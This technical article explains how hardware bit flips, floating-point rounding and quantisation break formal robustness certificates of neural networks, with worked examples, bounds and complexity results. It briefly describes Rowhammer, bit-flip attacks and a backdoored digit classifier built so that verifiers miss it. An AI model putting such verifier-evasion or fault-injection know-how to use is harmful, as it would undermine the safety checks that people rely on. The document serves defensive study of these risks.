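# Bit flips in hardware and the certificates of verified neural networks

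## What a network certificate says and what a bit flip changes

A neural network is a function made of layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a bias, and passes the sum on, usually through a ReLU, a function that leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training sets their values, which are then stored in memory as ordinary bits.

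A bit flip is a change in a stored or computed bit, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, that no program instruction specifies. Radiation causes some flips, weak memory cells cause others, and attackers have learned to cause them deliberately. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network behaves correctly on every input in some region, including inputs that nobody will ever test. The proof covers only the parameters the verifier was given, so if a bit flip later changes one of them, the proof no longer applies to the network that runs.

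### The certificate and its premise

The proof that a verifier produces is a certificate. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, set out the usual formal statement, which in a slightly more general form reads

$$\text{for every } x \in R,\quad f(x;\theta)\ \text{satisfies}\ P.$$

Here $x$ is an input, $R$ is the certified region, $f(x;\theta)$ is the output of the network with parameters $\theta$, and $P$ is the property. Szász and colleagues define $\theta$ as a vector of constant real parameters. A bit flip can change a parameter, which violates the assumption that $\theta$ is constant. The assumption that the parameters are real numbers also causes problems, even on hardware that never fails.

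An image classifier gives each possible label a score and picks the highest. For such a network, $R$ might contain every image whose pixels each differ from a given photograph by at most $\varepsilon$, and $P$ might be that the correct label keeps the highest score. The certificate then rules out adversarial examples near that photograph, which are images with small pixel changes deliberately chosen to change the label. The margin is the smallest lead, anywhere in $R$, of the correct label's score over the highest other score, and the property holds as long as the margin is positive. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It labels 83.54% of the test images correctly. For 66.04% of them a verifier could also prove that the label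 survives any change of up to 2/255 per pixel, which is two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

The other standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied an early prototype in which 45 small networks replace a lookup table, reducing the memory needed from more than two gigabytes to less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons. It takes five measurements (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. In one property, $R$ is a range of distances, angles and speeds that describes an intruder straight ahead, and $P$ is that "clear of conflict" never gets the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved this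 property for 42 of the networks in a little under eight hours of computing. Certifying a network of this size is now routine. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 questions in the ACAS Xu set, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

Verifiers work in two main ways, and many tools combine them. The first is bounding, in which the tool starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1, no bias and two inputs between 0 and 1 must produce a sum between −1 and 2, so its ReLU output lies between 0 and 2. The better tools carry linear formulas forward instead of plain ranges, which keeps the bounds tighter. If the bounds on the final scores show that the correct one is always highest, the property holds. If they are too loose to show this, the tool can split the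 problem into smaller cases. The second way is exact solving by mixed-integer programming. The tool rewrites the network as a set of linear constraints in which some variables may only be 0 or 1, with one such variable for each ReLU that could be either on or off. A solver then searches for an input in $R$ that violates $P$, and the property is proved if no such input exists. A sound verifier never proves a false property. A complete verifier always reaches a verdict given enough time, but this can take very long because the problem is NP-complete.

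Both methods take the parameters as given. Every later bound in the calculation above depends on the coefficients 2 and −1. If the 2 becomes a 3, the sum can reach 3. The old calculation is still correct for the original neuron, but it doesn't describe the changed one.

### One flipped bit in each number format

How far a bit flip moves a parameter depends on how memory stores the parameter. Quantised networks store parameters as small integers, typically of 4 or 8 bits. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a common scheme. The step size for each layer is the largest absolute value among its weights and biases, divided by $2^{Q-1}-1$ for $Q$-bit integers (127 for 8 bits). The scheme rounds each parameter to the nearest whole number of steps. Memory holds that integer in two's complement, a notation in which the top bit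 of an 8-bit integer counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32 and so on down to 1.

The integer 85 is 64 + 16 + 4 + 1, or 01010101 in binary. Flipping the top bit, which is the sign bit, changes it to −128 + 85 = −43. No single flip can change the integer by more than 128 steps, which is 128/127 of the layer's largest parameter. An error of this size can still do harm, because it has turned a strong positive connection into a fairly strong negative one.

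Floating point has no such ceiling in practice. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits that encode an integer $e$, and 23 mantissa bits that encode a fraction $m$. For ordinary values it stands for

$$(-1)^s \times (1+m) \times 2^{\,e-127}.$$

The number 0.078125 is $1.25 \times 2^{-4}$, so its stored exponent is 123, or 01111011. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, so the number becomes $1.25 \times 2^{124}$.

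| Stored value | Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 85, as an 8-bit integer | lowest bit | 84 |
| | second-highest bit | 21 |
| | sign bit | −43 |
| 0.078125, as a 32-bit float | lowest mantissa bit | about 0.0781250075 |
| | highest mantissa bit | 0.109375 |
| | sign bit | −0.078125 |
| | exponent bit worth 4 | 1.25 |
| | exponent bit worth 64 | about 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| | exponent bit worth 128 | 1.25 × 2¹²⁴, about 2.7 × 10³⁷ |

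*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) gives the general rule that flipping exponent bit $j$, counting from zero at the least significant bit, multiplies the value by $2^{2^j}$ or $2^{-2^j}$. Mantissa flips have a more limited effect. *RangeGuard* (2026) gives the bound that even if every mantissa bit flips at once, the value changes by less than its own size.

The effect of a bit flip depends as much on its direction as on its position. In the exponent, a flip from 1 to 0 can only shrink a parameter, so at worst it more or less deletes one connection, while a flip from 0 to 1 can make the parameter enormous. Most trained weights are smaller than 1 in absolute value, so their top exponent bit is 0 and flipping it makes them much larger. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), an early experimental study, traced large accuracy losses mainly to exponent bits, especially the top one, and to flips from 0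 to 1. Sign flips did little damage in that study, since they change a typical parameter by at most 2.

Flipping the highest exponent bit of 1.5 produces "not a number", rather than about $3.1 \times 10^{38}$ as *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) states. The flip changes the stored exponent from 127 to 255, which is all ones, a pattern that the floating-point standard reserves for infinity and "not a number". (The same flip turns 1.0 into infinity.) "Not a number" is arguably worse than a huge weight because it spreads through any sum that contains it, although some implementations of ReLU turn it into zero. For parameters of 2 or more, the highest exponent bit is already 1, so the flip shrinks them almost to nothing.

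Shorter floating-point formats differ in how exposed they are to bit flips. BF16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, keeps all eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format but cuts the mantissa to seven bits. The most dangerous bit is therefore one of sixteen rather than one of thirty-two. The older 16-bit format, FP16, has five exponent bits, so flipping the top one multiplies a value by at most 65,536.

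Physical tests have produced the floating-point failure that the arithmetic predicts. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) reports using electromagnetic pulses to disturb a chip that held a network's weights. In one block of ResNet18, an image classifier, the weights ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 before a single pulse and from about $-3.4 \times 10^{38}$ to $3.3 \times 10^{38}$ after it. Both ends of the range moved, so at least two weights must have changed, and the result does not measure the effect of one flip. The same damage is impossible with 8-bit and 4-bit integers because the step size limits every value.

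### Kinds of fault

Faults differ in how long they last. A transient fault corrupts only one calculation. A flip in a parameter held in main memory lasts until the program reloads its parameters, and until then the altered network processes every input. Lin and colleagues rely on this when they plan to flip bits once and affect all later queries to a language model. A permanent fault, such as a memory cell stuck at 0, remains after a reload, so the program writes the correct value but reads back a wrong one.

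Bit flips also differ in where they occur. A flip in a parameter gives $f(x;\theta')$, where $\theta'$ is the altered list. This is still a network of the same shape, and a verifier could in principle analyse it. A flip in an intermediate value, such as the output of one neuron, leaves $\theta$ intact but corrupts the computation for that input. A flip in the program code is the hardest to reason about, because the machine may crash or compute something that is not a network of the original form. Most attack research concerns weights, and Zhang and colleagues extend it to biases.

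A bit flip can be random or chosen by an attacker. A random flip in a 32-bit floating-point number hits the top exponent bit about one time in 32. An attacker aims for a bit whose flip does damage and gets as close to it as the attack method permits. An analysis has to state its fault model, which is the set of faults it allows, for example "any one bit in any one parameter". An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, so at 32 bits each there are more than 400,000 ways to flip one bit and close to ninety billion ways to flip two.

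Rowhammer is the best-known way to flip bits from software. Main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading one row rapidly and repeatedly makes charge leak from cells in the rows beside it, and some of those cells change value. The attacker doesn't need permission to write to the victim's memory, only access to rows next to it. Zhang and colleagues note that the attacker does not fully control how many bits flip or where. By default, their fault model allows changes in only one parameter.

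Servers usually guard against bit flips with error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits with each word. A common arrangement adds eight check bits to 64 data bits so that any two valid words differ in at least four bits. If one bit is wrong, the word differs from the correct version by one bit and from any other valid word by at least three, so the hardware can correct it. If two bits are wrong, the word differs from every valid word by at least two bits, and the hardware can report an error but cannot tell which correction is right. Three wrong bits can leave the word one bit away from a valid but wrong word. The hardware then flips a fourth bit, logs a successful correction and delivers the wrong word. This is a form of silent data corruption, which is a wrong result that the hardware does not report.

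### What happens to the proof

Suppose a flip turns $\theta$ into $\theta'$. The certificate for $\theta$ remains a correct proof, and someone who checked it line by line would find no mistake. The failure lies in a step that people rarely write down. The full argument for trusting the deployed system goes:

1. For every $x$ in $R$, $f(x;\theta)$ satisfies $P$.
2. The machine computes $f(x;\theta)$.
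3. Therefore the machine's output satisfies $P$ for every $x$ in $R$.

The verifier establishes the first line. The second is a claim about a physical object, and the flip makes it false. The third line then has no support, but it may still be true. The machine's answers do not change if the altered weight is finite and multiplies the output of a neuron that stays at zero for every $x$ in $R$. But a weight of $10^{37}$ on an active connection will usually make that connection's contribution far larger than any other in its layer.

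After a bit flip, the certificate therefore no longer proves anything about the network, although the certified property often still holds. A parameter is vulnerable if some flip within the fault model breaks that property, and many parameters may not be vulnerable. How often the property fails because of bit flips depends on how often stored parameters change and how often such a change breaks the property. Running the verifier again on the altered parameters $\theta'$ would give a new answer for the altered network, but usually nobody knows $\theta'$ or even that the parameters have changed.

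### The same gap without any fault

The second line of that argument can also fail on fault-free hardware. Most verifiers prove theorems about real numbers, but computers round after nearly every operation. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their solver used floating point and so could not guarantee soundness. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) later used rounding error to find inputs that showed two verifiers were unsound.

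Rounding is usually a very small disturbance, and the best measurement of its effect comes from Murray (2026), *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The certificates rest on a bound $L$ on how fast the winning score's lead can shrink as the input changes. An input is certified against changes of size up to $\varepsilon$ if its lead exceeds $L\varepsilon$. Murray tested an existing certifier that worked in exact fractions and whose software had been formally proved correct. The tests found false certificates for three normally trained image classifiers, but only at values of $\varepsilon$ between roughly $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the values people use, such as 0.3 for the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection, a search among ordinary images found none.

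Murray then tampered with the parameters by adding a million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but in floating point the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The altered MNIST network still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier still passed 9,549 of 10,000, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the CIFAR-10 network, the same change produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total. The size of the rounding error thus depends on $\theta$, and the certifier did not account for that error.

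Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the arithmetic of the machine. Their simplest example uses a neuron that computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ from left to right. The answer is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where rounding removes the 1. When this neuron was connected to a hidden backdoor in a digit classifier, the classifier's accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other, and all ten verifier set-ups tested failed to detect the backdoor. The attack needs a malicious author, so it is weak evidence about ordinary networks, but it disproves the idea that a sound proof about $f$ is automatically a sound proof about the running program.

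The verification competition's organizers have met a milder version of this problem, in which a counterexample very near the boundary of a property can count as valid on one machine and invalid on another. Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 compromise, in which judges recompute each output in one fixed software environment and put those within $10^{-4}$ of the limit in a separate category. They concede that no such rule makes the verdict independent of the implementation. Another approach is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding, but the tools for this are not ready. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small neural-network programs. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%.

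Quantisation opens a wider gap than 32-bit rounding between the network as verified and the network as run, and the evidence for this comes from networks that were not built to fool a verifier. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, checked the same MNIST classifier in real arithmetic and in the exact integer arithmetic that the hardware would perform. Of the 244 images they could compare across all versions, 25.0% were robust in the real-valued network but open to attack at 6 bits. The figure fell to 2.9% at 8 bits and 0.4% at 10. A few images were robust only after quantisation. More bits did not always help, as some images were robust at 7 bits but open to attack at 9 and 10. A certificate for one bit-width is therefore poor evidence about another, at least when the widths are small.

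Quantisation changes nearly every parameter by up to half a step, while a bit flip changes one parameter, possibly by a large amount. In all these cases, the remedy is to prove the theorem about what actually runs. Giacobbe and colleagues did so by encoding the integer arithmetic exactly. Murray kept the real-number analysis and added a bound, with a machine-checked proof, on how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the certified region. Both could do this because the format and its rounding rules are known before the network runs. The $\theta'$ that a bit flip will produce is not known in advance, so a theorem has to cover every $\theta'$ that the fault model allows.

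## What theory proves when weights may change

If a network is small enough, one can list every altered version the fault model allows and check each by hand. Zhang and colleagues use such a network as an example, with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two classes, no biases and 4-bit weights. They work through the flips of one weight at one input, and the same arithmetic extends to all the weights and to a whole region of inputs.

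### All 32 flips in a 4-bit network

Memory holds the hidden weights as the integers −7, −3, 3 and 7, in steps of 0.1, and the output weights as −7, 0, 6 and −1, in steps of 1/7. (Zhang and colleagues once print 0.5 for the weight 0.7, but the stored integer and their worked output both require 0.7.) For inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the network computes

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(-0.7x_1-0.3x_2),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(0.3x_1+0.7x_2),$$

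$$y_1=-h_1,\qquad y_2=\tfrac{6}{7}h_1-\tfrac{1}{7}h_2,$$

and picks the class with the higher score. At the input (1, 1) the hidden outputs are 0 and 1 and the scores are 0 and −1/7, so the network picks class 1.

The certified region is every input with both coordinates between 0.5 and 1.5. The sum inside $h_1$ is at most −0.5 there, so neuron 1 stays off and $h_1=0$. The sum inside $h_2$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Hence $y_1$ is always 0 and $y_2$ is at most −0.5/7. This certifies the unaltered network over the whole region, because class 1 always wins by at least 1/14 (about 0.071), with the smallest margin at the corner (0.5, 0.5).

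Each weight has four bits, worth −8, 4, 2 and 1, so there are 32 ways to flip one bit. The table gives the integer that results from each flip.

| Weight | Stored integer | Flip −8 | Flip 4 | Flip 2 | Flip 1 | Worst effect in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ to neuron 1 | −7 (1001) | 1 | −3 | −5 | −8 | none |
| $x_2$ to neuron 1 | −3 (1101) | 5 | −7 | −1 | −4 | sign flip: class 2 in part of the region |
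| $x_1$ to neuron 2 | 3 (0011) | −5 | 7 | 1 | 2 | sign flip: tie in part of the region |
| $x_2$ to neuron 2 | 7 (0111) | −1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | sign flip: tie at one corner |
| neuron 1 to $y_1$ | −7 (1001) | 1 | −3 | −5 | −8 | none |
| neuron 2 to $y_1$ | 0 (0000) | −8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | sign flip: class 2 everywhere |
| neuron 1 to $y_2$ | 6 (0110) | −2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | none |
| neuron 2 to $y_2$ | −1 (1111) | 7 | −5 | −3 | −2 | sign flip: class 2 everywhere |

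Three flips change the class, two produce ties, and the other 27 are harmless. All five that do damage are sign flips.

A single test on an ordinary input would reveal either of the two sign flips in the output layer. Turning the 0 into −8 lowers $y_1$ to $-\tfrac{8}{7}h_2$, and turning the −1 into 7 raises $y_2$ to $h_2$. Either change makes the network choose class 2 at every input in the region, including (1, 1).

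The sign flip that turns −3 into 5 is much harder to notice. At (1, 1) the sum inside $h_1$ becomes −0.7 + 0.5 = −0.2, so neuron 1 stays off and both scores are unchanged. But at (0.5, 1.5) the sum is −0.35 + 0.75 = 0.4, so the neuron turns on. With $h_2=1.2$, the scores are −0.40 and about 0.17, and class 2 wins. Class 2 also wins wherever else $x_2$ is more than about 1.62 times $x_1$, a condition that holds in 15% of the region. A test at one random point in the region would miss the fault 85% of the time, and a test at the centre, the most natural choice, always misses it.

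The ties come from flips that turn neuron 2 off. When 3 becomes −5, $h_2$ is zero wherever $7x_2\le 5x_1$, which is 23% of the region, and both scores are zero there. When 7 becomes −1, this happens only at the corner (0.5, 1.5). Whether a tie counts as a failure depends on the convention. Zhang and colleagues give ties to the lower-numbered class, so the network would still predict class 1 after either flip, but a certificate that requires a positive margin fails.

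### The margin condition

Checking flips one at a time is hopeless for a large network, but a simple inequality clears many of them together. Suppose a fault changes one weight by $\delta$, and that the weight carries the output of neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ in the next layer. Let $Z_j$ be the largest absolute value that neuron $j$ outputs anywhere in the certified region. Let $G_i$ be the gain of the later layers, meaning the most that the correct class's lead over any rival can change for each unit of change in neuron $i$'s output. Let $m$ be the margin. The flip is harmless if

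$$|\delta|\, Z_j\, G_i < m.$$

Changing the weight by $\delta$ changes the sum inside neuron $i$ by at most $|\delta| Z_j$. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the neuron's output changes by no more than that. The later layers are unaltered, so the lead changes by at most $|\delta| Z_j G_i$. The lead was at least $m$ before the change, so it stays positive if this bound is less than $m$. For a bias, $Z_j$ is 1, and for an output weight, $G_i$ is 1 because the altered sum is itself a score.

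In the 4-bit network, the margin $m$ is 1/14, or about 0.071. Neuron 2 affects the lead only through its output weights, 0 and −1/7, so its gain is 1/7. Flipping the bit worth 2 in either of its incoming weights changes the lead by at most 0.2 × 1.5 / 7, or about 0.043. This is less than the margin, so the condition clears the two lowest bits of both weights. It also clears all eight flips in neuron 1's output weights, because $h_1$ is always zero. The condition never clears a harmful flip, but here it clears only 12 of the 27 harmless ones.

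A slightly more careful analysis recovers most of these 15. Six flips in the output layer and one in neuron 2 (3 to 7) can only widen the lead, which the condition does not account for because it does not use the sign of $\delta$. Another five flips are in neuron 1's weights. None of the five can raise the neuron's sum from −0.5 or below to zero, so it stays off. This brings the total to 24.

The last three show a weakness that is harder to remove. For example, the flip from 7 to 3 changes the lead by up to 0.4 × 1.5 / 7, or 0.086, which exceeds the margin of 0.071. But that change occurs where $x_2=1.5$, and the lead there is well above its minimum. At (0.5, 0.5), where the lead is smallest, the flip lowers it by only 0.029. The condition combines the largest change with the smallest margin, even though no single input has both. Verifiers that carry linear formulas through the network, rather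 than one number per neuron, avoid part of this imprecision.

If several weights change at once, their effects can multiply, because a fault in a later layer may amplify an error from an earlier one. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, handles this for networks with one hidden layer and inputs between 0 and 1. The bound is

$$|\text{change in the output}| \le c_1|\Delta_1|+c_2|\Delta_2|+\cdots+c_P|\Delta_P|$$

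for every input. The network has one output and $P$ parameters, $\Delta_q$ is the change in parameter $q$, and $c_q$ is that parameter's influence. Each hidden weight has an influence of 2, although no output weight in the unaltered network is larger than 1 in absolute value. The reason is that Soltanalian allows altered parameters to reach ±2, and the influence has to use the largest output weight that could result. Without some such limit, the sum would not be a valid bound.

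Integer formats themselves limit the size of weights. In the 4-bit network, no number of flips can make an output weight larger than 8/7 in absolute value, so the same argument gives finite influences for any combination of flips. In a 32-bit floating-point network, the limit is about $3.4\times10^{38}$, so the inequality still holds for finite values but is too loose to be useful.

### Bounded weight changes and the effect of depth

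Before anyone wrote a verifier for bit flips, researchers had derived certificates for small changes spread over many weights. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) takes one fixed input and lets every weight in a layer move by up to $\varepsilon$. It then looks for the largest $\varepsilon$ that provably leaves the predicted class unchanged. The analysis covers fully connected ReLU networks, and the paper notes that it extends to convolutional ones.

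In the first altered layer, the inputs to each neuron are known numbers, so the possible range of its sum follows from $\varepsilon$. If the range lies entirely above or below zero, ReLU is a straight line there and bounding it loses no precision. If the range runs from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, Weng and colleagues enclose ReLU between two parallel lines of slope $u/(u-l)$. For a range from −1 to 1, the slope is 1/2 and the lines are half a unit apart, so the bounds allow outputs that the neuron cannot produce. Passing these lines through the remaining layers gives a lower bound on the correct class's score and an upper bound on every other class's score. Both bounds loosen as $\varepsilon$ grows, so a bisection search can find the largest $\varepsilon$ at which the lower bound still exceeds every upper bound.

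If two layers change, the second multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain inputs. Weng and colleagues therefore switch to plain ranges from the second altered layer onwards, which gives sound but looser bounds.

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, give up some precision in return for a formula. They assume a network without biases whose activation function never outputs a negative number, never decreases and never enlarges differences, as is true of ReLU. The input is again fixed. If every weight in layer $N$ of an $L$-layer network moves by at most $\varepsilon$, and $N$ is not the last layer, the lead of the correct class $c$ over a rival $r$ falls by at most

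$$\varepsilon\,\lVert z\rVert_1\; s_{N+1}\cdots s_{L-1}\; \lVert w_c-w_r\rVert_1.$$

Here $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values entering layer $N$, and $w_c$ and $w_r$ are the output weights of the two classes. Each $s_k$ is the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron of layer $k$. For the last layer, the bound is $2\varepsilon\lVert z\rVert_1$. When several layers change, Tsai and colleagues sum one such term per layer, using the largest values that could enter each layer after the changes to earlier layers.

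This formula is the margin condition with all the weights in a layer changing together in the most damaging direction. It suits bit flips poorly because a flip changes a single weight by a large amount. In the 4-bit network at (1, 1), where the lead is 1/7, the formula allows changes of less than 1/28 in the hidden weights and less than 1/14 in the output weights. The smallest flip changes a weight by 1/10 in the hidden layer and 1/7 in the output layer, so the formula proves no flip harmless. Yet all 16 hidden flips and 14 of the 16 output flips leave the class at (1, 1) unchanged. Applied to one weight at a time, the margin condition proves all eight flips in neuron 2's incoming weights harmless at this input.

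Such bounds loosen with depth because they multiply the $s_k$ terms together. If a neuron has 100 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.05, its absolute weights sum to 5. Six layers of such neurons can multiply an early error by up to 15,625. Tsai and colleagues show that the worst case can occur, for example when the weights all have the right signs and every neuron in a layer has the same sum. But in trained networks, weights of opposite signs largely cancel, and many neurons are off.

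Weng and colleagues measured how fast the guarantee shrinks by certifying a 10-layer MNIST classifier against changes to one layer at a time. They compared the results with the "fault sneaking attack", which alters weights so that the network mislabels chosen images but labels most others as before. The attack lowered the network's accuracy from 97.8% to about 94%.

| Altered layer | Certified change per weight | Largest change by the attack | Attack ÷ certificate |
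|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 | about 9 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | about 170 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | about 1,800 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | about 21,000 |

Between layer 10 and layer 7, the certified change falls about 4,000-fold, while the attack's change falls by less than half. Weng and colleagues attribute the certified drop to bounds that loosen as they pass through more layers. They also read the shared trend as a sign that earlier layers are intrinsically more fragile, but the attack figures support that only weakly. Most of the 4,000-fold drop probably comes from the certification method rather than the network. However, the attack doesn't find the smallest harmful change, so the true limit lies between the certified and attack values.

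These certified ranges are far too small for bit flips. With the 8-bit scheme described earlier, flipping even the lowest bit changes a weight by 1/127 of the layer's largest parameter. In layer 10, that change would fall within the certified range only if the largest parameter were below about 1.05. In layer 7, the largest parameter would have to be below about 0.00025, which would be very unusual for a trained layer.

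The bounds have been more useful for guiding training and compression. Weng and colleagues kept quantised weights close to their certified ranges, which raised the test accuracy of an 8-layer classifier of house-number photographs by around 10% compared with unconstrained quantisation. Tsai and colleagues added their bound, along with a penalty on the $s_k$ terms and similar totals, to the training objective of a small MNIST network. They then searched for damaging weight changes of various sizes. The area under the curve of accuracy against the size of the change was about twice as large for the best network trained this way as for an ordinary one. This is evidence that the quantities in the formula matter even where the formula is too loose to certify anything.

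### The difficulty of an exact answer

Loose bounds leave many flips undecided, which raises the question of how much computation an exact method would need. Complexity theory answers this by placing problems in classes. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem.

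For a network with fixed weights, the problem is to decide whether some input in the region violates the property. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, recall the standard argument that this problem is in NP. The short proof is an activation pattern, which lists the ReLU neurons that are on and those that are off. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either passes its sum through or outputs zero, so the whole network becomes linear. The checker then looks for an input that satisfies a set of linear constraints. This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Finding the right pattern is the hard part, because $n$ neurons have $2^n$ possible patterns.

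Soltanalian shows that the hard cases do not all depend on delicate coincidences among the weights that a little noise would destroy. The proof turns logical formulas of $m$ clauses into networks with one hidden layer. Each formula either can be satisfied completely or has at least a tenth of its clauses unsatisfied under every assignment, and telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. In both cases the network's maximum output is at least $m/60$ away from the threshold for the verdict. The proof then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias.

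By the inequality with the influences $c_q$, the total effect of the noise grows in proportion to $m$, but more slowly than the margin does, so the verdict stays the same with probability at least $1-e^{-m/8}$. A fast exact verifier for the noisy networks would therefore solve the original logic problem, which would give fast randomised methods for all of NP. Unless such methods exist, adding noise to the weights doesn't make the worst cases easy to verify exactly. The theorem is about the worst networks an adversary could pick, and Soltanalian says explicitly that it doesn't make typical trained networks hard to verify. Gaussian noise is also not much like a bit flip.

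### Weights that vary continuously

In that result, the verifier receives the weights after noise has altered them. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies the harder case where the verifier must allow for every possible alteration. Each parameter may take any real value in its own interval around the intended value. The problem is to decide whether some choice of parameters, together with some input in the region, produces an unsafe output.

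Wurm proves that this problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ), the class of problems equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This class contains NP, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger, though nobody has proved this. For networks that use ReLU, asking whether every choice of parameters is safe for every input is complete for the complementary class, ∀ℝ.

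The first result holds even for networks of identity nodes, which output their sums unchanged. With fixed weights, such a network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly resolve the usual verification questions. The difficulty arises when the weights are unknowns, because each weight multiplies the previous layer's output. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are successive weights, the output contains the product $\theta_1\theta_2x$, which is a constant times $x$ when the weights are fixed but a polynomial of degree three when they are unknown. Deeper networks produce products of higher degree.

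Wurm's proof turns systems of equations into networks. It starts from a known ∃ℝ-complete problem whose variables lie between 1/2 and 2 and whose constraints all have the form $a+b=c$ or $ab=1$. The network has one input, fixed at 1. Each variable becomes an uncertain weight on a connection from that input, so the node at the other end has the variable's value.

To express $ab=1$, Wurm adds another weight $q$ that the network uses on two connections. One runs from the input to a new node, which takes the value $q$. The other runs from the node for $a$ to a second new node, which takes the value $qa$. An output counts as unsafe only if the first new node equals $b$ and the second equals 1, which together force $ab=1$. Sums need no extra weights, because they are already linear conditions on the outputs. A fault can then reach an unsafe output exactly when the equations have a solution.

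Guessing and checking weights is difficult when the weights may have to be irrational. For example, the constraints $a+a=b$ and $ab=1$ have only one solution in the allowed range, $a=1/\sqrt2$ and $b=\sqrt2$. The network built from them is unsafe only if two weights take exactly these values, which can't be written with finitely many digits. Larger systems can have solutions with no known description short enough to serve as an NP proof.

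The problem is still ∃ℝ-complete even if each interval in a network with $P$ parameters extends only $P^{-c}$ on either side of the intended value, for any constant $c$ fixed in advance. Wurm takes this from earlier work on packing problems, which showed that such equation systems remain just as hard when every variable is known to lie in a tiny interval. Better manufacturing tolerances would therefore not make the exact question easier in the worst case.

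However, the theorem depends on exactness. The unsafe outputs in the first construction are the exact solutions of a list of equations, and an output that misses them by a millionth is safe. In the ReLU version, the network computes a total error that can never be negative, and the network is safe if this total never reaches zero. A verifier that is allowed to answer "unknown" when the margin is extremely small doesn't have to settle such cases.

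Wurm also lists three questions that the proof leaves open. The first is about networks that use each parameter on only one connection, which the proof doesn't cover because its construction needs $q$ twice. (Reusing parameters is realistic for convolutional layers, which share weights.) The second is the safety question for identity networks. The third is about networks with only one uncertain parameter, and it matters most for hardware faults. Wurm thinks this case is probably NP-hard and probably not ∃ℝ-hard, but proves neither. For ReLU networks, NP-hardness is immediate because the uncertain weight can be on a connection that always carries zero, which leaves the ordinary verification problem.

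### A finite set of flips

Wurm motivates the continuous model with bit-flip attacks and radiation as well as with analogue chips. The model fits analogue chips well, because they hold weights as physical quantities that all drift a little, but it fits digital memory badly. Flipping one bit can change a 4-bit weight to only four new values and a 32-bit weight to only 32, and none of these is an irrational number such as $1/\sqrt2$.

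Zhang and colleagues had already stated in 2025 that the problem with a finite set of flips is NP-complete. Their proof of membership in NP guesses the flips and a real-valued input, then runs the altered network on that input. The weak point is the input, since an arbitrary real number need not have a finite description. The activation-pattern argument repairs this. The following version is a derivation from those two ingredients and does not appear in either paper. To prove that a ReLU network has a harmful flip, it is enough to supply:

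1. the bits that flip;
2. the activation pattern of the altered network at some bad input;
3. the rival class that draws level with or overtakes the correct one there.

The checker flips the bits, which fixes the weights, and uses the activation pattern to replace each ReLU with a linear rule. It then solves a linear program for an input that lies in the region, produces that pattern and gives the rival class a score at least as high as the correct class's. If such an input exists, a standard theorem on linear programs guarantees one whose coordinates are fractions of polynomial length. Every step takes polynomial time, so deciding whether a harmful flip exists is in NP.

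For the 4-bit network, the whole proof for the sign flip of −3 consists of the top bit of that weight, the fact that both hidden neurons are on, and class 2. The linear program then finds a matching input, and (0.5, 1.5) is one it could return.

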